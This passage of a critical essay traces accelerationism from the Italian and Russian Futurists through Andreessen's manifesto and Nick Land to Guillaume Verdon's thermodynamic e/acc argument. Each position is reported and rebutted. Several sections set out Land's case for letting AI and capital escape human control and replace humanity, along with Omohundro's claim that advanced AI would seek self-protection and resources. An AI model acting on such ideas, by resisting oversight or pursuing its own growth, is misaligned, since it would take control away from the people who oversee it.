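Russia had its own Futurists, who had much the same tastes but went to the political left. In their 1912 manifesto, *A Slap in the Face of Public Taste*, they proposed throwing Pushkin, Dostoevsky and Tolstoy overboard from the ship of modernity. They did not regard themselves as Marinetti's followers, and when he visited Russia in 1914, the poet Velimir Khlebnikov handed out a leaflet against him. Vladimir Mayakovsky, the best known of them, made patriotic posters at the start of the war but soon began writing a long poem against it. He welcomed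 the Bolshevik revolution and made propaganda posters for the new state.

Both sides used the image of a wedge. In 1914 Marinetti and his friends published a leaflet that showed a wedge, with Futurism at the tip, driving into Austria and Germany. 1914-1918-online notes that it resembles the wedge the Russian artist El Lissitzky later used to depict the Red Army's attack on the Whites.

Italian Futurism also had a left wing. According to Studio International (1973), Boccioni told the Futurist poet Libero Altomare in 1909 that he admired Marinetti in art but kept to his own Marxist convictions in politics. The communist Antonio Gramsci recalled Marinetti saying that workers had a better feeling for Futurism than the middle classes did.

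So a love of speed and struggle did not decide which side a Futurist took. Local circumstances seem to have mattered more. Russia's war had ended in collapse and revolution, while Italian nationalists felt cheated of a victory. The love of a clean break may still have had some influence, since Russian and Italian Futurists both despised slow compromise, and the leading figures of both movements ended up serving dictatorships. Two movements are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that the aesthetic made some kinds of politics more attractive than others.

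### Benjamin's charge

In his 1936 essay "The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction", the German critic Walter Benjamin made the stronger accusation that fascism lets the masses express themselves while leaving the ownership of property as it is. People get parades, films and a leader to adore, and they feel part of something grand, but they get no new rights. Benjamin called this making politics aesthetic. He thought it always ends in war, because only war can mobilise a whole population and all its technology without changing who owns property.

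Benjamin's main example was Marinetti, who had written about the war in Ethiopia that war is beautiful because it begins to turn the human body into metal and combines gunfire, ceasefires, perfumes and the stench of decay into a symphony. Benjamin concluded that humanity had become so estranged from itself that it could experience its own destruction as "an aesthetic pleasure of the first order".

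Benjamin's political theory is too sweeping. The Soviet government also turned politics into spectacle, after it had abolished most private ownership of industry. In 1920 it had thousands of performers re-enact the storming of the Winter Palace. Many states also hold grand ceremonies and stay at peace.

His moral point is harder to dismiss, because Marinetti saw the victims and used them as material. In 1909 he turned the dead dogs into a neat comparison with laundry. In 1914 he wrote that the flight of a red-hot cannonball made the sight of dying human flesh "almost negligible". Italian aircraft were already dropping mustard gas on Ethiopians when he put the smell of corpses into his symphony.

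That record is consistent over more than 25 years, but it is only one man's. Boccioni called the same kind of shelling beautiful and still noticed who was crying. Mountaineers find beauty in struggle without wanting anybody hurt. They differ from Marinetti in how highly they rank that beauty. For most people it is one good thing among several, and pity can outweigh it. Marinetti wrote that art can be nothing but "violence, cruelty, and injustice", and he dismissed moralism along with cowardice, so he had little left to weigh against it. Valuing beauty in struggle therefore only permits indifference to victims, but making it the highest value leads to that indifference. Anyone who wants faster AI because the result would be magnificent can likewise be asked what they would allow to count against it.

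Critics still use Benjamin's phrase. In *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism*, Demos (2026) applies it to AI-made political images, which he thinks create the appearance of a popular movement instead of reflecting a real one. His criticism is about how politicians use AI, and it gives little guidance on how fast anyone should build it.

### A sentence with one word changed

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) included three sentences that he said paraphrased "a manifesto of a different time and place". They come from the seventh point of Marinetti's manifesto. In the English translation, *The Futurist Manifesto*, the last of the three describes poetry as "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown", meant to make those forces bow before man. Andreessen changed only "Poetry" to "Technology". According to Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto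 revisited*, technology has become the new Futurist poetry. Andreessen didn't name Marinetti beside the paraphrase, but listed him at the end among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

The change alters the meaning more than it might seem to. A poem can be violent only figuratively, and a reader who dislikes it can stop reading, whereas technology acts on the world, including on people who never chose it. On the other hand, the forces of the unknown could be diseases or unsolved problems in physics, neither of which warrants sympathy.

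The sentence also loses its support when it is applied to technology. Marinetti claimed that a work of art without aggression cannot be a masterpiece. Even if he was right, it doesn't follow that good technology requires aggression, since a vaccine can work whether or not its inventor felt aggressive.

The quoted sentence ends with the unknown bowing "before man". Marinetti assumed that the driver was in control, although he had just driven his own car into a ditch. Andreessen says that people will always be the masters of technology. Christiano and Hinton doubt that this will stay true of AI, so the ending assumes that the risk argument is wrong without answering it.

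### The charge of technofascism

Some critics think Andreessen's borrowing from Marinetti shows where Silicon Valley's politics are heading. Toscano's December 2026 essay includes his taste for Marinetti among the evidence usually cited, but Toscano thinks it is tempting to make too much of what the tech right says. He puts more weight on infrastructure. His main example is Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software, he says, helps states track, detain and kill people. He adds that governments of both left and right built most of these instruments before the present wave of far-right politics, and that the change is in how they fit together.

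He also gives an economic reason in *The Dead Labour of Thought* (2026), an earlier version of the argument published by Communis. He argues that an industry that needs huge investment and ever more energy and water, while promising to automate away most jobs, will naturally look to the concentrated power of the state for protection. This is plausible, but dependence on the state is not fascism, since railway and nuclear companies have relied heavily on democratic governments.

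Defenders of Andreessen can reply that sharing a phrase with Marinetti does not show that he shares Marinetti's politics. Andreessen left out Marinetti's praise of war and contempt for women. He names authoritarianism and statism as enemies, and says that the ultimate moral defence of markets is that they divert people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions". He also writes that technology doesn't care about anyone's race or sex.

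This reply refutes the inference from the quotation, which was also a case of the genetic fallacy, but it doesn't settle what Andreessen or his allies will do. Marinetti also praised the "destructive gesture of freedom-bringers", and he left the Fascists over the Church and the king but returned when they were in power, so his stated dislike of authority was a poor guide to his conduct. The laws, contracts and candidates people support would be better evidence, as Toscano's own emphasis on infrastructure also suggests.

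Critics of the industry can also reject the label. In *Worse than Fascism*, Shekhovtsov (2026) finds "techno-fascism" misleading because fascists glorify the nation or race and want a total state, while the "techno-oligarchs" are radical individualists who strip the state of everything but its power to coerce. He considers them more dangerous than fascists. His distinction fits the two manifestos fairly well, since Marinetti wanted to revive Italy and Andreessen wants to free entrepreneurs. But Andreessen also wants America to be militarily strong, and a company that sells surveillance software to governments benefits from a state that keeps buying it.

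## Nick Land and the case for letting capital and machines escape human control

Marinetti expected machines to make man stronger, but Nick Land, an English philosopher born in 1962, expects them to replace us and doesn't think that is a reason to slow down. He has held this view since the early 1990s, first among left-wing radicals and later as a hero of the far right. Silicon Valley's accelerationists took much of their vocabulary from him, but most hope for a better outcome for humanity than he does.

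### From Paris to Warwick

Land started from *Anti-Oedipus*, by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They thought every society steers people's desires into approved channels, such as duties to a lord or a clan. Capitalism loosens these channels, because workers can sell their labour to strangers and money can buy almost anything. Deleuze and Guattari called this loosening "deterritorialisation" and asked how a revolutionary should respond. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market, but Deleuze and Guattari thought this resembled fascist economics. They preferred to "accelerate the process", since the flows the market had released were perhaps not yet free enough.

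Lê (2018) explains in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?* that they also thought capitalism ties desires down again as fast as it frees them, because it can organise production only through families and states. They warned that a society that lost all such ties would break down, but Land dropped this warning while keeping their enthusiasm.

Land was then teaching philosophy at the University of Warwick. In 1995 he and Sadie Plant, a feminist theorist of technology, founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group of students, artists and musicians who mixed philosophy with computing, science fiction, the occult, rave music and amphetamines. Its members included Mark Fisher, later a well-known critic of capitalism, and the musician Kode9. At a conference in 1996, Land lay on the floor and recited cut-up poetry in what one listener called a "demon voice", according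 to The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). The unit lost its funding, and by 1998 Land had suffered a breakdown and left academia.

Two of his texts from those years still circulate widely. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), he wrote that what looks to humans like the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence, which has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. In "Meltdown", a talk he gave at Warwick in 1994, he described markets learning to manufacture intelligence while politics "tries to get a grip", and said that "nothing human makes it out of the near future".

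Land may mean the invasion fairly literally. *Pensare sull'orlo del collasso*, an Italian study of his theory of time, attributes to him the view that the future is as real as the past and can interfere with the present. His economic argument doesn't depend on this view. If each step towards AI funds the next, AI development may look as though something in the future were pulling it along.

### The loop and the brake

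Land explained the mechanism most plainly in 2017, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. He begins with two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room at about the same temperature, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm. Positive feedback amplifies a change instead. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a sound, the speaker plays it back louder, and the microphone picks that up too, until the sound becomes a howl.

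Land thinks markets and technology form a self-reinforcing loop. Trade brings in profits, which pay for better machines, which make cheaper goods, which bring in more trade. He calls the two together techno-capital. "It grows in order to grow," he writes, and mankind is its "temporary host, not its master".

Anything that holds the loop back works like the thermostat, and Land includes law, tradition, morality and democratic politics. In the 1990s he called human resistance to outside forces the "Human Security System". He adds that these restraints are failing because deliberation takes time, and institutions have less of it as events speed up. As a result, he argues, public debate about acceleration begins "just in time to be too late".

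Intelligence comes into the loop because markets reward whoever calculates better, so firms buy more calculating power. Eventually machines do the calculating and design their own successors. Land took this last step from I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who had predicted that machines able to improve themselves would soon far surpass people. Lê notes that they meant it as a warning, whereas Land wanted people to go along with it. On a visit to San Francisco in 2026, he was particularly impressed by the chief data officer of Numerai, a hedge fund where AI makes the trades. The officer was working as hard as he could to replace himself with software.

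This describes the AI industry fairly well. The New Yorker reports that building for AI accounted for almost 40 per cent of American economic growth in 2025. But positive feedback doesn't go on for ever. Microphone feedback stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches full power, and an epidemic slows when there are too few people left to infect. AI might run short of electricity, chips or customers, and we can't tell from the theory of feedback whether that would happen before or after people lost control.

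Efforts to restrain a technology also sometimes work. Governments phased out useful, profitable chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The AI laboratories' September 2026 endorsement of a slower pace is much weaker evidence, because endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out.

### Stories that make themselves true

The CCRU's best-known invention is the word "hyperstition", from "hyper" and "superstition". It means a fiction that becomes true partly because people believe it and act on it.

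Suppose engineers and investors come to believe that superintelligence, an AI far beyond any human mind, will arrive soon whatever anyone does. Investors fund AI companies so as not to miss out. Engineers join those companies because other work seems pointless, and each company hurries because it expects its rivals to hurry. Superintelligence then arrives sooner than it would have, even if nobody had good evidence for the belief at the start. Land's story about an AI assembling itself out of human resources could have the same effect on the people who build AI.

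This effect is real but limited. Belief can bring forward only what is possible anyway, so enthusiasm cannot produce a perpetual-motion machine. The effect can also favour caution, since investors who expected governments to stop dangerous projects would not fund them. Hyperstition also makes the future depend partly on what people decide to believe, which is hard to reconcile with Land's claim that human decisions hardly matter.

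### The left-wing version

Noys named accelerationism in *The Persistence of the Negative*, where he criticised French writers of the 1970s, including Deleuze and Guattari, who seemed to think that if capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, radicals should want more capitalism. He summed up their position as "the worse the better", and explicitly connected it with Land in a 2014 book.

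Accelerationism appealed to some of Noys's readers. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", in which they argued that the left had become too fond of small, local projects and should take over the systems of finance, production and logistics for collective ends. One of their models was Cybersyn, a network of telex machines and a control room with which Salvador Allende's government tried to manage Chile's economy in the early 1970s.

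In *Escape Velocities*, Williams (2013) gave two reasons for abandoning Land's position. The first was that capitalism had not delivered the succession of shocks from the future that Land had promised. People had got "marginally improved consumer gadgetry" while politics and culture stood still. Deregulation had even arrived together with Victorian family values, much as Deleuze and Guattari would have predicted. The second reason, Williams argued, was that Land confused speed with acceleration. Society might be moving fast, but only towards the same goal as before, accumulating more capital.

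The complaint about gadgets is less convincing now that private companies have built AI systems that are clearly more than marginal improvements. Williams also thought that only a society beyond capitalism was likely to explore space seriously, but a private company, SpaceX, now launches more rockets than any government. His other complaint is still a good one, because a company can use an astonishing invention to sell advertising, and Land gives no reason to think that more speed would lead to better aims.

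Land replies to the left that anything able to keep acceleration going will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital", which makes him right by definition. If a socialist state built better AI than any company, he could count that state as capital too. His claim that only capital accelerates would then not help us judge whether markets or governments are better at it.

### Land against democracy

After his breakdown Land moved to Shanghai, where he worked as a journalist and edited travel guides. In 2012 he published "The Dark Enlightenment", a long online essay that gave a name and a philosophy to neo-reaction, a small anti-democratic movement of bloggers. He took many of the essay's ideas from Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin wanted companies to own states outright and treat the residents as customers, who could leave if they disliked the service.

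This appealed to Land because he thinks elected politicians win votes by spending money that could have gone into new technology. He called democracy "looting the future". He also described the belief that all peoples are equal as a religious dogma. The art magazine Spike accuses him of "rampant antisemitism".

The change was smaller than it looks, according to Lê, who wrote a 2025 book about Land. Land always wanted to break people's habit of putting themselves at the centre of things. In the late 1980s he hoped a revolution would do it, but by 1993 he had decided that capitalism was more destructive than any revolutionary.

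Land's politics still doesn't fit well with his account of techno-capital. If techno-capital is already escaping everybody's control, it hardly needs a sympathetic monarch. The record doesn't suggest that democracy slows AI much either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all developed in the United States, where elected governments paid for much of the early research. Land could say that AI advanced there in spite of democracy, but then democracy slows AI less than he claims, and he has less reason to want it removed.

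### Who judges whom

Most people who ask whether AI is good mean good for humans, a standard Land thinks they have no right to assume.

Land argues that human values have no standing outside humanity. We care about love, loyalty and fairness because caring about them helped our ancestors survive and have children. But more intelligence is useful to almost any mind, whatever it wants. A mind able to improve itself will therefore seek more of it, and minds that do so without limit will beat those that hold back to protect some older value. He concludes that the most advanced minds will end up valuing intelligence above everything else. They will also understand us far better than we understand them, so they will be in a position to decide what we are worth, and our opinion of them will matter about as much as a chimpanzee's opinion of us.

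Land supports this with a thought experiment in his essay "Will-to-Think". Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't predict. Land argues that if Gandhi refuses, he must trust something else more than intelligence to guide him in doing right, and he can't defend that choice without relying on the intelligence he distrusts.

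Part of this argument is persuasive, because thinking does change people's values, often for the better, and few adults would want to keep the values they had at age ten. Telling Land that his conclusion would be terrible for humans is also no use, because he agrees and considers it irrelevant.

But if kindness has no cosmic standing, intelligence has none either. Malcolm Pollack, a conservative blogger, makes a similar reply in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. He suspects that there may be a God who sets higher purposes, but writes that if there isn't, he is free to choose any goal he likes, such as the health and happiness of human societies or simply loving his neighbour. Land had dismissed such concerns as "monkey business", and Pollack concludes that he is "with the monkeys".

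Land also treats winning as proof of being better. A virus that killed everyone would have beaten us without showing that it was better than we are. Gandhi also has more choices than taking the pill or refusing it. He could try a smaller dose, look for a safer pill, or wait to see what happened to other people who took it. A ten-year-old changes gradually as he grows up and can usually see why, but a person replaced by a machine hasn't changed his mind at all.

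### Whether every clever mind wants the same thing

Land's prediction about advanced minds conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, a central idea in the study of AI risk. In Nick Bostrom's version, which Jessica Taylor quotes in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, a mind could in principle pursue almost any ultimate aim, however clever or stupid it was. The name treats intelligence and goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. The usual example is a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

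Supporters of the orthogonality thesis agree that clever machines would have some aims in common. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself, gather resources and become more efficient. Supporters regard these aims as means to the machine's final goal. In a blog post, "Against Orthogonality", Land replied that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He wrote that nature has never produced a final value except by letting a means grow out of proportion. People's love of sweet things may be an example, since sugar helped our ancestors stay alive and we now enjoy it for its own sake.

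The standard reply is that a machine can keep treating intelligence as only a means to another goal. The paperclip machine would make itself smarter because that produces more paperclips, and would stop once further thinking meant fewer paperclips overall. It would also protect its goal, since a version of itself with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

Land's remark about nature even supports his opponents' case. People enjoy sugar, friendship, sport, music and gossip because drives that began as means to other ends grew out of proportion. If final values arise this way, we should expect advanced minds to have many different ones, and there is no obvious reason why valuing intelligence should displace all the others.

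Land has a better case against the idea that a real machine would keep a silly goal forever. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay sympathetic to him, accepts that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it and that very strange minds are possible. But it argues against expecting a mind that reflects on and improves itself to stay bound to some thin goal it happened to pick up in training. Humans provide some support for that argument, since evolution selected us for having descendants and we invented contraception. Taylor, who credits Land with inspiring many of her thoughts, also rejects orthogonality, though she doesn't adopt his position.

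None of this is a reason to build AI faster. If Land is right, nobody can make a superintelligence keep caring about people, which is a more pessimistic conclusion than Christiano or Hinton has drawn. If Bostrom is right, a superintelligence might care about almost anything, so it would be sensible to learn how to choose its goals before building one.

### Technology as a myth

In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), the preface to a new edition of his 2014 book, Noys argues that accelerationists, like the Futurists, turn technology "from a social reality into a mythic force". He puts much of the blame on Nietzsche, whose followers he says prefer will and myth to reason. Fisher had called Land "our Nietzsche". Noys admits that Nietzsche's influence also weakened his own earlier work.

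Noys's better point is that if technology is a force of nature, there is no use asking who owns or controls it. In practice, boards of directors decide how much to spend on training AI, and governments decide who may buy the most advanced chips. The people making these decisions can be identified, and they could decide differently.

Land would say that anyone who holds back will lose their place to someone who doesn't. That is often true of a company acting alone, but less true when rivals must all follow the same rule, which is why governments regulate banks and fishing fleets.

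Another critic, the philosopher Reza Negarestani, objects to the way Land argues. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he describes confronting a position that "immunizes itself against reasons". Land treats anyone who objects to techno-capital on moral grounds as part of the Human Security System, so the objection seems to confirm the theory. Defining capital as whatever accelerates is the same trick. It protects the theory from criticism, but it also means no evidence could support it.

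Land says that philosophers should never remake reality in a human image. Lê reports that the philosopher Ray Brassier, who edited Land's collected writings, also accuses Land of doing this himself, because the inhuman force Land finds at work in history looks remarkably like a human market economy.

### An attempt to keep human agency

Wolf Tivy accepts far more of Land's theory than these critics do. In his November 2023 Palladium essay, *Make Yourself Human Again*, he recalls that Land once politely called him a "monkey socialist" for wanting the economic system to keep serving human purposes. He now thinks Land was right about most of it. He complains that many accelerationists haven't noticed that the argument leads to extinction, and says the honest ones admit this.

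Tivy then uses Land's Darwinism against Land's followers. He argues that living things compete as small, selfish units because nothing else works. In his view, people who give up having a family to serve the growth of intelligence will get nothing back for their effort, and will lose out to people with ambitions of their own. He says the same of people who devote their careers to preventing AI doom. He advises people to forget the long-term destiny of mankind and build up their own powers, so that if humans must lose, they at least "go down with such a fight" that they deserve to be remembered.

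This is a good answer to accelerationists who enjoy feeling helpless. It also shows that admiring the struggle for life doesn't obviously lead to serving the machine. But it doesn't make anyone safer. Tivy admits that people pursuing their own ambitions may drive humanity to extinction, and calls that "part of the game". If everybody took his advice, nobody would be trying to slow the process, and it would go much as Land expects.

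### What Land's admirers leave out

Andreessen has written that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is". Lê considers this a complete misreading of Land. In his Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026), he argues that white-supremacist terrorists and technology optimists have both mistaken accelerationism for a way of getting the society they want. He writes that accelerationism began as "one man's ecstatic philosophy of human extinction". On his reading, Land wants to confront people with the fact that they will die and that none of their beliefs or ideals will survive them, and a superintelligence would do this more thoroughly than any philosopher could. In his 2018 article, Lê even said that Land sees the prospect of our destruction as a reason to strive towards it.

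Land's own words mostly support Lê. A writer who calls mankind a temporary host is not promising it a long and comfortable future.

People can accept Land's account of a process that grows only in order to grow without sharing his hopes for where it leads, but they then need to explain why that process would keep benefiting people once it could continue without them. Tivy describes a view, common among pessimists, that technology has benefited humans because humans had a monopoly on intelligence. Companies needed people to do the work and buy the products. If AI can do the work, and perhaps the buying too, two centuries of rising living standards are a poor guide to what comes next. Land has at least noticed this problem, and Andreessen's confidence that machines will keep working for us doesn't solve it.

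### Who reads Land

Soon after Donald Trump's first election, Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer* suggested that Land, unlike Yarvin, had no real access to power. It added that any likeness between Land and Trump's adviser Steve Bannon might be little more than "a shared excitement for all things huge and fast".

Land is certainly better known now, though people can know of him without having read his books. Andreessen has called him his favourite philosopher, the Financial Times has written about him, and in October 2025 Tucker Carlson spent nearly half an hour of his show discussing Land's ideas about AI with a guest who thought those ideas concerned demons.

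There is also some evidence that people read Land's work. Silicon Valley workers told The New Yorker that more and more reading groups there were taking it up. Tivy's essay quotes several of his blog posts and argues with them in detail. In February 2026 about a hundred people came to a party for Land in San Francisco. David Holz, the founder of the image-generating company Midjourney, hosted it, and Numerai's founder had flown Land in. Afterwards a group gathered round Land at a fire pit, and many mentioned working for OpenAI, Anthropic or Midjourney. They kept coming back to his 1994 line about nothing human getting out of the near future. One asked what the point of politics was if humanity was doomed, and another asked about the point of having children.

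This shows that some people who build AI know Land's work and take it seriously, but not that he has changed what their companies do. Guests at a party for a philosopher are not a fair sample of an industry, and AI companies would have plenty of commercial reasons to hurry without him. The reporter found the guests admiring but unsure about the world they were making, and their questions did not suggest especially right-wing views.

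The musician Grimes told Land that she felt an urge "to make it stop and see beauty more". Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". If he is right, she will admire the result only because AI has changed her taste. Someone deciding whether to build that AI can judge only by the taste they have now, and can't count the approval it would produce as a reason to build it.

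## Effective accelerationism and the argument from thermodynamics

Nick Land described techno-capital as a process that grows in order to grow. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, thinks thermodynamics explains why it grows and gives people a reason to help it. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which he wrote that his side was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". He had set out his reasoning in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a page of points he admitted he had put together quickly.

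### The argument in steps

The notes are long and full of jargon, but the main line is:

1. Life arose through dissipative adaptation, a process proposed by the physicist Jeremy England, in which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy (roughly, energy so spread out that it can no longer do work).
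3. Things that copy themselves use up more free energy, so evolution is a special case of this principle.
4. Intelligence is a faster version of the same adaptation, because it lets living things spot patterns that lead to resources.
5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism sends resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is a form of intelligence too.
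6. Competition adapts better than control from the top, because the speed of adaptation depends on variety.
7. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the growth of larger, smarter civilisations that extract more free energy.

Steps 4 and 5 don't need the physics, because brains help animals find food and prices help firms find customers regardless of any thermodynamic tendency. The argument depends mainly on steps 2, 6 and 7.

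The wording also changes between the second step, where matter turns free energy into entropy, and the end of the notes, where civilisation turns free energy into "utility". Burning down a library produces a lot of entropy and very little utility, so a law about entropy wouldn't automatically apply to utility.

### What England and his colleagues worked out

If someone films a billiard ball rolling to a stop and plays the film backwards, a resting ball gathers heat from the cloth and shoots off. The laws of motion allow this, but nobody will ever see it. In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks worked out how much less likely the backward version is:

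P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(Q / kT)

P(forward) is the probability that a system follows a particular path from its starting point. P(backward) is the probability that it retraces the path from the end, with every velocity reversed and any outside force running in reverse order. Q is the heat that the forward path releases into the surroundings, T is their temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The function exp is the exponential, which grows very fast.

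If Q is zero, both directions are equally likely. If Q is ten times kT, a tiny amount of heat, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse. For a billiard ball that starts at one metre per second, the ratio has roughly nine billion billion digits.

Crooks's relation compares a path only with its own reversal. England wanted to know why matter ends up in one arrangement and not another, and for that he needed to compare two different outcomes. Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, did this with an equation of four terms. In simplified notation it is:

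ln [P(A→B) / P(A→C)] = −ΔD + ln [R(B) / R(C)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

A is the starting state, and B and C are two states the system might reach in a given time. P(A→B) is the probability that it reaches B, and ln is the natural logarithm, so the left side is positive when B is the likelier outcome. Δ means the value for B minus the value for C. The other symbols are:

- D is the distance of an end state from thermal equilibrium, the evened-out condition that matter settles into when nothing drives it. Being closer to equilibrium makes a state likelier.
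- R is the probability of going back from the end state to A in the same time, with velocities and the outside force reversed. It may seem odd that easy reversal helps, but a low barrier is easy to cross in both directions.
- Ψ (psi) is the average work dissipated on the way, divided by kT. This is energy that the outside force puts into the system and the system then loses as heat. More of it makes a state likelier.
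- Φ (phi) is a correction for how much the dissipated work varies from one route to another. More spread makes a state less likely.

Verdon's argument relies on Ψ, but Φ can cancel nearly all of it. If every route to B dissipates 10 units of work, Ψ is 10, Φ is zero, and B gets the full benefit. If half the routes to C dissipate nothing and the other half dissipate 20, the average is still 10, but the spread reduces the benefit to about 0.7. A system can also use energy to cycle through the same arrangements, which produces heat without making any new arrangement more likely.

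The idea behind Ψ is that energy from outside can push matter over a barrier it would hardly ever cross by itself. If the matter then loses that energy as heat, it can't use it to get back, so the change tends to stick. Perunov, Marsland and England's 2014 draft of *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* illustrates this with a single particle that can hop left or right. An outside force rhythmically raises and lowers the left-hand state and the barrier in front of it, timed so that hopping back is equally hard from either side. At the best moment in the cycle, the particle is more likely to hop left, by exactly the factor predicted from the extra heat.

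After many such changes, matter may look as if it had adapted to the force that drives it. This has some experimental support. The draft cites an experiment in which silver nanorods assembled under coloured light and formed clumps tuned to that colour.

### A tree, two planets and the universe

The equation applies only when a system exchanges heat with surroundings at a steady temperature, called a heat bath, and an outside force does work on it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique on the rationalist forum LessWrong, accepts England's derivation and examines what it can predict under those conditions.

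The critique starts by imagining a tree and its soil inside a wall that lets only light and heat through. Sunlight is the driving force, and the surrounding air and earth are the heat bath. The leaves store some of the light's energy as sugar, which the tree later burns, releasing heat. Without the tree, the light would warm the soil directly and about the same amount of heat would come out, so Ψ hardly favours the tree. Rotting matter is also closer to equilibrium than a living trunk, and in the long run the tree dies.

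A defender could say that dark leaves absorb more light than pale soil, or that the boundary is in the wrong place, since a box of air at treetop height absorbs more sunlight with leaves in it than without. Both comparisons are correct, but a law of cosmic progress shouldn't depend on the colour of the ground or on where someone draws the box.

The critique next draws the system boundary around the Earth. Light arrives from the Sun, whose surface is at about 6,000 kelvin, and its energy leaves as heat from a planet at about 288 kelvin. Living things take some of this energy and pass it along a food chain, but nearly all of it ends up as heat radiated into space, as it would on a dead planet. Mercury, which has no life, takes in roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth, because it receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much per square metre and has 0.38 times the radius.

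The equation compares two futures of one system, and Mercury is a different system, so this isn't a strict test. But it does refute the slogan that more dissipation means more life. D and R explain the difference, and they depend on the planet's entire chemistry. Calculating them would require working out the biochemistry first, which would make the equation unnecessary.

The universe as a whole doesn't meet the conditions, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it drives it. Verdon could limit his claim to the many regions that do, such as planets near stars. But then the "will of the universe" would be only a tendency of some matter in some places, and three other terms could counteract it.

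Using entropy as a guide would also favour dropping matter into large black holes, which nobody in e/acc wants to do. Black holes hold far more entropy than stars and living things do, and dropping matter into a large one produces much more entropy than feeding it to bacteria. Verdon would say that he cares about the energy a civilisation uses to maintain itself and grow. That is a more attractive goal, but the second step doesn't support it.

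### Caveats from the physicists

England and his co-authors had pointed out many of these limits. In the 2014 draft, Perunov and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that their exact result could be "at all useful". First, a physicist needs the probabilities of reversal to use it, which means knowing the rate of every possible change in the system, and someone who knew all those rates could simulate the system instead. Second, very improbable routes dominate the averages in the result, so it depends on the heat from events too rare to measure. Perunov and colleagues partly got round this by counting only the likely routes. They added that systems do not simply follow the paths with the highest average dissipation.

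Marsland and England (2017) returned to the problem of rare events in *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems*. They also described how many physicists in the mid-twentieth century hoped that Ilya Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production would lead to a general theory of matter away from equilibrium, but others soon found counterexamples.

England has also warned that matter which absorbed a lot of energy while forming may not keep absorbing it. For example, a loud enough note can make a goblet vibrate until it shatters, and the shards no longer respond to the note. Verdon's argument depends on a tendency to capture ever more energy, but England's result is about how an arrangement formed. The most likely outcome may be matter that, like the shards, has stopped absorbing much energy.

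Other scientists have been cautious too. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial", because a path that is more likely than its own reversal need not be more likely than completely different paths from the same starting point. *The world beyond physics* (2022) calls England's picture very elegant but leaves open whether real living things behave as it describes.

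The draft does give Verdon's third step some support. Perunov and colleagues write that the Darwinian and thermodynamic accounts become the same where matter consists of things that copy themselves. But then the physics adds nothing to Darwin's account for predicting which species, company or country will win.

### Fisher's theorem and markets

In his sixth step, Verdon cites Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which he paraphrases as saying that average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. He concludes that a society that suppresses variety will adapt more slowly.

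To illustrate the theorem, suppose half of a population of bacteria leave one descendant each and half leave three, so the average is two. If the descendants reproduce at the same rate as their parents, three quarters of the next generation will leave three, and the average will rise to 2.5. If all the bacteria had left two, selection could not have raised the average.

But if the successful half had merely landed near some sugar, their descendants would do no better than anyone else's, and the average would stay at two. So Fisher's theorem concerns only additive genetic variance, the part of the variation that comes from the separate average effects of genes and that parents reliably pass on. This excludes variation due to luck or to particular combinations of genes, which sexual reproduction breaks up. The theorem also covers only the direct effect of selection. Average fitness can still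 fall because the climate changes or competitors improve, as George Price explained in 1972.

Companies vary widely, but much of the variation is due to luck, and they have nothing as reliable as genes to pass on. A successful firm can choose the wrong new leader, and its rivals can copy its methods without being its descendants. Economists have built models in which low-cost firms grow faster than others, so average costs fall faster when costs vary more between firms. This result depends on a firm's costs persisting from one year to the next, which has to be checked for each industry.

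Fitness also means different things in biology and in markets. A bacterium is fit if it leaves many descendants. A company can grow by making better medicine, but it can also grow by dumping waste in a river or buying its competitors. Even if Fisher's theorem applied to markets, it would show only that variety makes firms better at growing.

### From what nature favours to what people should do

Even if the physics and the biology both worked, they would describe what tends to happen, while the seventh step is about what people should do. The LessWrong critique notes that infant death was natural too, and people have fought it with great success. It adds that somebody who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity, so if people can choose to slow AI, the universe's tendency towards acceleration can't be all that strong. A reader's comment under Verdon's notes gives the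 example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer and explains how her body will nourish the soil.

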